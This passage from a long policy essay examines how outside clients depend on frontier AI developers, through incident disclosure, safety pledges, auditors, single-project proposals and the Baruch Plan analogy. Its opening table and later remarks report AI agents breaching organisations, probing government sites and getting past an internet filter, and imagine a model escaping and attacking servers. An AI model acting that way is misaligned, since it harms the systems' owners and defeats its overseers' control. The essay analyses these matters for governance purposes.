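| Outsiders use Mythos Preview | From 7 April | 21 April | Bloomberg |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's agents probe government websites | Summer | Late September | OpenAI |
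| OpenAI's agent gets past an internet filter | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

The developers deserve some credit for three of these five, because they reported incidents that embarrassed them. OpenAI also acted on what it found, shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters. A delay of a few weeks in reporting doesn't prove concealment, as Britain's institute also took until August to publish a report on its own July incident.

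The three months before Anthropic's disclosure are harder to excuse. If the company did not know about the earliest breach, its monitoring was poor, and if it did know, it delayed telling others. Any such list also omits incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true average delay is probably longer than the table suggests, and clients cannot estimate what is missing.

### Promises that changed

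Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company intends to take as its models become more capable. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

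A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the strongest models will soon come from less careful companies, which could leave a client worse off. But the client can no longer tell from Anthropic's safeguards alone whether Anthropic would stop. It also has to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on what rivals have not yet released. Anthropic was also able to make the change by itself, because only the risk to its reputation held it to the old pledge. Patell and Guest doubt that this kind of penalty is large enough when much is at stake.

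On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it released Fable 5 for general use. It may have finished the safeguards, and American and British officials had tested the model before release. It may also have lowered its standard. Outsiders could not easily tell which, because Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

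Developers have sometimes done more than they promised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August. Such pauses protect clients as well as promised ones do, but clients can't count on them when planning.

### Embedded evaluators and paid auditors

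Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the companies to embed third-party evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

An evaluator working inside a company could learn of an incident while it is happening, and would have seen how close the Fable 5 safeguards were to ready on 2 June. The benefit to a client would depend on whether the evaluator could publish findings without the company's consent, and on who could end the appointment. The evaluator's nationality would also matter, because the June export order covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. A British evaluator at the company would have lost access to the two models along with them.

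Some proposals would have governments license private "independent verification organisations" that compete to certify AI developers. Supporters argue that these bodies would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier that reports to federal overseers. Connecticut's pilot scheme allows up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court.

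However, developers would typically choose and pay the verifier. If four of Connecticut's five verifiers ask for expensive changes and the fifth does not, the fifth will attract business, and the others will have a reason to ask for less. Aviation has a related problem, since Boeing's own employees have certified parts of its aircraft on the regulator's behalf. A state could revoke a lax verifier's licence, but it would need enough expertise to recognise laxity, and it turned to private verifiers because it lacked that expertise.

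AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to examine the developer closely and charge more for dangerous practices. This seems a better incentive than an auditor's fee. It is weaker for very large disasters, where the damage could exceed what the insurer would have to pay. The insurance would also do little for a hospital in Nairobi unless the hospital could bring a claim that the policy covered.

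### When only one firm has a safety duty

Most businesses buy AI from a company that adapts a developer's model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Benjamin Laufer warns that weak rules aimed only at the adapting company can make the final product less safe. His argument comes from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which treats the two companies as players in a game.

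In the simplest version, the developer first brings the product's safety to a level *b*₀, at a cost of *b*₀². The application company then raises it to *b*₁, at a cost of (*b*₁ − *b*₀)². For each company, every extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Customers pay *b*₁ for the finished product, and the companies share the money. If they share it equally, the developer earns *b*₁/2 − *b*₀² and the application company earns *b*₁/2 − (*b*₁ − *b*₀)².

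Without regulation, each company adds safety until a further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the application company to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then do nothing and rely on the application company to reach 0.49 alone. The application company will do so because its share of the revenue (0.245) just covers its cost (about 0.240). The developer earns more than before, the application company earns almost nothing, and the product is slightly less safe.

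The regulator could instead require 0.5 from the developer and 1 for the finished product. Both companies then earn more than they did without rules, and the product is twice as safe.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Application company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the application company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
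| Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The companies would not reach this better result by themselves. If the developer contributed 0.5, the application company could add only 0.25 and earn about 0.313, leaving the developer with 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5. Rules on both companies work as a credible commitment, because each can invest knowing that the other must too.

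Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak rule on the application company backfires however the two companies share the revenue, unless one takes all of it. In another of their examples, with three application companies, a rule on those companies alone lowers safety in two of the three markets. A minimum safety level cannot lower safety if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway.

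The model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. In practice, the maker of a medical app can check the app's summaries of doctors' notes but can't easily find a flaw hidden in the underlying AI model. If the developer does less safety work, the application company may be unable to make up for it however much it spends, and the harm could be greater than in the theoretical model. But a developer that sells one AI model worldwide is unlikely to make it less safe because Kenya has regulated medical apps. The danger is greater if the rule covers a large market, or if many countries adopt similar rules.

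Many countries might do so, because a government without a frontier developer can regulate its own hospitals and software companies much more easily than Anthropic. The European Union is large enough to try both, and its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and on companies that build on them. But Just Security criticizes the Act for requiring developers to reduce serious risks without specifying by how much, so Europe has not yet quantified the minimum, in Laufer and colleagues' terms.

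## Proposals for one lead project

Most of the dependence described so far arose unplanned, but some researchers would rather plan it. They would concentrate the development of the strongest AI in one project and settle in advance who owns it, who can check it and who shares the results. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Their proposals range from one company's promise to step aside for a rival to a worldwide ban on every developer but one. Most rely on the argument that a project with fewer rivals can spend longer on safety.

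### Why fewer racers might be safer

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument into mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody.

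A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while if *e* is 1, it thinks another team's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. With *n* teams, these two effects balance when each team chooses

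*s* = *c* / [1 + *e*(*n* − 1)],

up to the maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with one rival therefore sets its safety level at half its capability, and a team with four rivals sets it at a fifth. The most capable team wins, and its capability averages μ*n*/(*n* + 1). With μ at 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows.

| Enmity (*e*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
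| 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 40% |

In the model, a team with no rivals can choose full safety without giving anything up, so the chance of disaster falls to zero. This is the argument for a single project, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions that rivals are the only reason to cut corners and that a team that wants a safe AI can always build one. A real monopolist might hurry to meet a president's deadline, or might take every known precaution and still fail because nobody knew how to make the system safe.

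The table also shows that reducing enmity can lower the risk more than merging teams. At full enmity, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 83% to 67%. Keeping all five teams but reducing enmity to 0.1 lowers it to 40%. At that level of enmity, a merger hardly helps, because the best of two teams is usually less capable than the best of five and has a smaller lead to give up for safety.

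Risk also rises when skill matters less than corner-cutting. With five teams and enmity at 0.5, halving μ raises the chance of disaster from 72% to 86%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, more surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the five teams knew nobody's capabilities, including their own, the chance of disaster would fall from 72% to 60%. So inspectors who told each side how far the other had got could do harm, unless they also showed how careful the other side was.

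### A promise to step aside

The simplest way to reduce the number of competing developers is for one of them to drop out. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

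The promise needs no treaty and would take effect at the most dangerous stage of the race. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to building AGI and shared the right values. The rival would keep ownership of its project and owe nothing to OpenAI's customers, who would get no vote and no inspection rights. Those customers would have only the charter's general commitment to use AGI for the benefit of all.

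The promise in OpenAI's charter seemed to gain some legal weight in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, and needed two state attorneys general not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new corporation to publish the charter and describes it as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The same critics welcomed the renewed promise but warned that it would legally bind the corporation only if it were part of the certificate of incorporation, which did not include it.

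Six months later, OpenAI published a different set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five, none of which includes a promise to stop competing. Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This would allow a joint pause without requiring OpenAI to give up its own project. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, and quoted Altman as saying that the answer to AGI's corrupting power was "for no one to have the ring".

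The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, as the memorandum requires. But in its policy agenda from earlier that month, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the guide to its work. OpenAI therefore still publishes the promise but has given little reason to expect that it will keep it. California might argue in court that a company can't publish principles as its own and ignore them, but a foreign client could not, because it isn't a party to the memorandum.

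The memorandum does preserve a stronger power, letting the nonprofit's safety committee halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee answers to a board of eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' website. The committee has power only over OpenAI's own models, so it could slow OpenAI down but could not make the company help a rival.

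### One Western project, with or without the allies

A government could also merge the developers in its own bloc. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) expect that a merger would need substantial involvement by the US government. They think it would probably end the race among Western companies, but they are unsure how it would affect the race with China. Pooling chips might put the project so far ahead that it could slow down without losing its lead. Bureaucracy might instead make the project slower than the companies it replaced, and China might speed up in either case.

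Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They would rather improve the governance of whatever arrangement emerges than push for a merger. Their uncertainty is reasonable because much depends on the terms. If the US government ran the project alone, the only checks on it would be Congress, the courts and the project's own staff, and foreign clients would receive only what the government chose to offer.

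Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to give the allies better terms. He proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and Anthropic. They would share the cost of enormous computing clusters and train frontier models there. Three other institutions would support the partnership:

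- National regulators would assess the risks before a large training run, audit data centres and eventually approve or refuse releases.
- An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common safeguards and check that countries followed them.
- Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries that followed the safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

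The project would begin with a pilot and grow with each generation of chips. If it went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private developers would then have to join or work on smaller models, although no law would stop them from competing. People in member countries could use the finished model remotely. Alternatively, licensed bodies in each country could hold copies, and the international agency would check that nobody leaked a copy or retrained it for dangerous purposes.

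That would give allied clients much better access than they have now, but very little control. Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, simple majority, or votes weighted by contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. Any of these could produce gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the others. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

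The allies could leave if they were unhappy. Belfield thinks this gives them real influence, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, and British and Canadian researchers. The allies might even build a rival project together. He admits this would be "very much a second-best alternative", partly because East Asian members rely on the United States for defence against China.

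The partners' threat to leave would also weaken as the project succeeded and Washington needed them less. An ally that had helped pay for a data centre in Texas could not take its share home, so it would have to get its access terms in writing before it contributed.

One of Belfield's reasons for including allies is now somewhat weaker. He expected clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would force companies to bet everything on one investment, and he saw shared public funding as the alternative. But American companies are already investing on that scale alone. The US government can get very large clusters without European taxpayers, so the allies' strongest leverage is probably their place in the chip supply chain.

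Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments, and the high rankings for legitimacy and resistance to misuse assume that the allies could restrain a partner that makes the final decisions.

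### One builder for the world, or shares for everyone

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis propose a single global project in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). The consortium, MAGIC, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it collectively, enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere and share the benefits equitably. Companies could still make narrow AI, such as a system that reads X-rays.

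The consortium proposed by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis is the most complete version of the argument from the race model, since it would reduce the number of teams to one. It is also the hardest to bring about. They deliberately leave aside the politics of the moratorium and the rules for enforcing it. Enforcement would require inspecting large data centres everywhere, including in China. The consortium would then have a near-monopoly, and a member that objected to its decisions would have no other supplier. A small state's influence would depend almost entirely on the voting rules. If votes were allocated by contribution, the state would be relying on the largest contributors, much as it does today.

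Bostrom, who helped create the race model, has since suggested a much less dramatic arrangement. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving development to one or more companies but letting people, funds and governments around the world buy shares in them. Shareholders would vote as they do in other companies, and each company's host government would regulate it. Everyone who held shares would profit from AGI, including those in countries that could never build it.

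Most of the laws and institutions needed for foreign governments to own shares in the lead developer already exist, which is a great advantage over a new world body. A shareholder can also go to court if the company breaks its obligations. But courts in the host country apply that country's laws, and its government can change those laws, tax the profits or nationalise the company. If the Kenyan government had owned 2% of Anthropic in June 2026, it would still have lost access to Fable 5 and would also have borne part of the cost of the shutdown.

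A financial stake doesn't give investors test results either, unless they insist on them when they buy. Forethought suggests that middle powers (advanced economies other than the United States and China) could make a similar deal, investing heavily in leading developers in return for guaranteed access. This would work best with a developer that badly needed the money, and might not help much if the US government ordered the developer to break the guarantee.

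| Proposal | Owners | Who decides | Who inspects | What outsiders receive | What restrains the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise | The rival that is ahead | OpenAI decides when to step aside | No one in particular | A general promise of shared benefits | Reputation |
| One Western project | Depends on the merger | Probably the US government | American institutions | Whatever Washington offers | Congress, courts and staff |
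| Belfield's partnership | Allied governments and companies | The US government, after consulting | National regulators and an international agency | Remote use or licensed copies, for members | Allies' threat to leave and withhold chips |
| MAGIC | Member states | Member states, collectively | Members, to enforce the moratorium | An equitable share of benefits, for signatories | The other members |
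| Bostrom's open investment | Shareholders anywhere | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | The host government | Profits, for those who buy shares | Company law and courts |

### Concentrated power and lost checks

People who fear a single project often fear more than an ordinary monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. The rules about ownership and votes in the table would then be something like a constitution. They would be written before anyone knew how powerful the project would become, and its leaders might later be able to ignore them.

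Several projects can also check each other in ordinary ways. Anthropic could defend Fable 5 in June by comparing it with rivals' models, and Hugging Face was free to disclose the July attack by OpenAI's agents. If the only frontier model had belonged to a secret government project, there would have been no rival models to compare it with, and officials might have classified both incidents.

Belfield replies that power is already heavily concentrated. When he wrote, only four or five technology giants and their partners could work at the frontier, so a merger would perhaps reduce the number from four to one. He adds that secrecy is harder in a joint project. Several parliaments would debate such an expensive programme, whereas the Manhattan Project hid its funding from Congress, and the partners would expect to see evidence before a risky training run.

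This is a good argument for preferring the partnership to a secret American project. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer it to the present market, because going from four developers to one removes choices that clients and employees now have. A hospital that distrusts one developer can buy from another, and an engineer who thinks the safety tests are a sham can take that knowledge to a competitor. Belfield's partners could give their views, but he doesn't expect them to have a vote.

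How much this matters depends on what a person thinks is most likely to go wrong. If the greatest danger is that people lose control of an advanced AI, it may be worth accepting a powerful government to gain more time. If developers can control AI fairly easily, the greatest danger may be the people who control it. Hadshar and Davidson give the second danger a lot of weight in their guess against centralisation, so somebody more worried about the first could accept most of their analysis and still want one project.

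### One place to steal from

A single site is easier to guard than several. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company met the third level, which would probably be enough to stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. A government project could vet its staff, have them work in sealed rooms and ban their phones. Companies are unlikely to go that far on their own, because such rules slow research and drive people away.

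Merging projects also leaves fewer targets for theft. If each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of losing its model to a foreign state, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. For a merged project with the same level of risk, it would be 10%. But a foreign intelligence service would concentrate its efforts on that project, and if it succeeded, it would get the best model in the world and everything the four companies knew.

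Including allies makes the model harder to secure. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen, and Belfield acknowledges that his case is still a worry in discussions like this one. Giving licensed copies to every member country would improve the allies' position but also create more places from which to steal the model. Washington could cite that risk as a respectable reason to refuse them copies.

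Governments could provide guards, vetting and secure buildings to several developers without merging them, though at a higher total cost. The risk of theft alone is therefore a weak argument for a single project, unless good security is so scarce that a government can protect only one project.

Better guards can't prevent accidental errors. If a single project trained its models with a flawed safety method, every country that used those models would inherit the flaw. Competing developers also copy each other's methods, so their mistakes are not independent, but their methods still differ somewhat. A second project that worked differently could reveal problems that the first had missed.

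### How rivals would react

In the race model, rivals can only speed up. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman consider what else rivals could do in a national race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Supporters of such a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China has every reason to stop the United States from winning, by force if necessary. They add that racing makes a loss of control more likely, and that even a safe victory could undermine democracy by giving the winning government so much power.

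They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless without a penalty for breaking them. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to a race but will race if it suspects the other is racing. Reliable inspection could be enough to prevent a race, because neither side would want to cheat if it knew the other was holding back.

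This seems right for a government that thinks the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI. A government that expected to win safely might prefer winning to restraint, which would put it in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore partly about technical safety, and it would help if both governments saw the same evidence about how controllable their models were.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any project that looks likely to give one country lasting dominance. A rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think the great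 powers are already in it. They want governments to make it more stable by making clear what would provoke an attack, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection.

The analogy with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. A state relying on sabotage would have to strike before its rival succeeded, at a moment that is much harder to recognise. It might act too late if it waited for certainty, or bomb a data centre running hospital software if it acted early. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to stop, as would progress from better algorithms rather than more chips.

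Even so, the threat makes a single lead project less attractive. The clusters Belfield proposes would be large, expensive and easy to find, and clients throughout the alliance would depend on them. He thinks adversaries would fear a joint project less than an American one, because it would be hard to persuade a dozen governments and companies to support a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to share information about training runs, and could pass some of it to China. This is plausible, but because the partnership would work by denying China advanced chips, Chinese leaders might well see it as an attempt to keep them permanently behind, however open it was.

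Some people would also give allies the power of sabotage. Under Forethought's plan, middle powers could keep supplying chips to the United States in exchange for access to frontier AI, and demand kill switches on American data centres in case Washington later broke the agreement. Unlike a threat to stop supplying chips, a kill switch would still give them leverage after the United States had all the chips it needed. This would be an extreme form of credible commitment, and the plan treats it as an option for a much later stage.

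### Would two guarantors be better than one?

The United States and China have tried a more modest approach, in which they would keep their separate developers and talk about the dangers. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Axios and Reuters reported the agreement. A Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

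In the race model, such talks would lower enmity without changing the number of teams. With two teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 39%. Real talks might achieve far less, but they would target a factor that matters a lot in the model, and they don't require either government to trust the other with its best AI.

A third country would benefit if the incident channel stopped a crisis, but it might not hear about the incident. If an American model escaped and attacked servers in both China and Brazil, the channel would warn Beijing, while Brazil would have to wait for the American or Chinese government to share what it knew.

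A country that listened to both governments might also hope for two opinions about each model. It already has something like this for Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which American and British testers have assessed. Chinese testers can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because the developers keep the weights private. The country would therefore have no second opinion on the models most American allies rely on unless Washington let Chinese testers examine them, which is hard to imagine in the near future.

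Having two possible guarantors could improve a client's bargaining position more quickly. Forethought argues in its plan that China is the only credible alternative to the United States for frontier AI, and that middle powers should be willing to turn to it if Washington refuses them adequate access. It even considers having them threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, though it admits this is far from politically acceptable today. If the threat were believable, the United States would have more to lose by cutting off its clients.

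However, this bargaining power comes from the same rivalry that makes the race dangerous. Forethought's author recognises that a world with several strong powers may be more prone to war and reckless competition, and worse at preventing the spread of biological weapons. If the two guarantors became friendlier, those dangers would shrink, but so would a client's chance of playing one against the other. The guarantors might agree that nobody else should have the strongest models, since both would have reason to fear those models spreading.

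A third country would do best if the two governments cooperated on safety and competed for its business, but it has little influence over whether they do either. Brazil or Indonesia could buy from both and watch how each behaved, though they would have to pay for some duplicate systems. Britain and Japan have less freedom because they also depend on the United States for their defence. An ally that threatened to send chips to China could lose that protection as well as its access to a model.

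## Nuclear weapons: the Baruch Plan and the American umbrella

An ally that sent chips to China would risk losing American protection, which rests partly on nuclear weapons. In 1945 the United States was the only country that had them, and other governments had to decide how much to rely on it. Some hoped for a shared international authority, many came to depend on American promises, and a few built weapons of their own.

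*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from this history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. The differences also matter less when the question is what a powerful state will do for the weaker states that depend on it.

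### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study the international control of atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its proposal, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

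The consultants rejected both a simple ban and a ban enforced only by inspectors. If nations kept running dangerous plants themselves, they would keep competing, and an agency that only policed them would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. The Oak Ridge plants that separated uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, were easy to find because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but future plants would not necessarily be so large. The people responsible for preventing atomic war had to be the first to learn of a better method of separating uranium, and the consultants thought this would happen only if those people did the development work themselves.

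They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a monopoly on everything "intrinsically dangerous". An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives.

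Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine and running small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also generate power from "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb. Somebody who diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from these reactors would require about one kilowatt from the dangerous plants that made the fuel, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, and gave the Authority the job of redrawing it.

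The monopoly also made inspection simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully enrich uranium, anyone else's enrichment plant was a violation, whatever its owner claimed it was for.

The consultants' argument that inspectors need experience developing the technology they police also applies to AI testing institutes, most of which have never trained a frontier model. Their proposed international Authority is harder to copy, because AI has no obvious equivalent of uranium ore and the same large cluster of chips can train both dangerous and harmless models. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) also points out that governments could control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry. The closest modern version of the Authority, the proposed MAGIC consortium, would greatly disrupt the AI industry because it would be the world's only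 developer of advanced AI.

### The order of disarmament

Under the plan, the United States would give up all its bombs, its private stock of uranium and its enrichment plants in stages. The committee fixed only the first step in its account of the transition, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The Authority had to start by getting control of raw materials around the world. Nations would negotiate the timing of most later steps, including the transfer of Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

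America would disclose its knowledge in stages too. Delegates at the United Nations would get enough theory to understand the proposal, the Authority would get practical information as it took on each task, and America could withhold the details of weapons until late in the process.

The committee expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, so it was offering to trade a declining asset for a lasting system. It also reassured Americans that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have plants on its territory and be in "a favorable position". A Soviet reader could draw the same conclusion and see it as a reason for concern.

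Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His plan kept the Authority but emphasized punishment much more than the earlier report, which, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. Baruch wanted "condign punishments" for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants or interfering with its work.

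Baruch said in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that nations first had to agree on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how.

Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties in the Security Council, including penalties against itself. Baruch proposed to remove that right for atomic violations only. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Long debates in the Security Council could use up most of that time. Time reported that some delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

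### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, he called for a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons, with nations to consider how to make sure everyone obeyed it only after it took effect. His draft also required the destruction of existing bombs.

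| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of raw materials | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed under the ban |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | Nations keep them |
| Punishing violators | No veto | Security Council, with the veto |

Gromyko explained his objections at length in February 1947, in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and of continuing to make bombs to pressure other countries into accepting its terms. He agreed that violators should be punished, but said the Security Council had to decide on punishment under the Charter's existing rules. Removing the veto, he argued, would assume that the great powers were the most likely violators. He was willing to let a control body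 make everyday decisions by majority vote.

Soviet delegates also disliked international ownership. In March, Gromyko warned that unlimited control by an outside authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs (Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*). His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky later argued that the control body could easily paralyse a country's development, according to a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand.

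These were reasonable worries. The Soviet Union would have had to let foreign surveyors examine its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs, and a majority made up largely of America's friends could have voted to punish it. The Americans had an equally good objection to Gromyko's sequence, under which they would have destroyed their weapons in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

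Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all inspection, and within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control. Holloway notes that this doesn't mean Stalin wanted an agreement, because he also had reason to present a sensible alternative and deny Washington a political victory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

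Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Relations were already deteriorating, and by mid-1946 the American administration had lost any hope it had in the plan. They also caution that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

The Commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council then made the vote irrelevant. Canada, Brazil and the other smaller members had supported a system that would have given them a share in controlling the technology, but they couldn't create it while the two strongest states disagreed. An international body for AI would face the same difficulty if Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on who should give up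 what first.

Some later agreements succeeded. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The treaty suited the guarantors, and most clients accepted a permanent disadvantage.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain started the first concerted bomb programme of the war, but paused it because it was short of resources and sent its experts to join the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. In return, Franklin Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill at Quebec in August 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, the two leaders also agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan.

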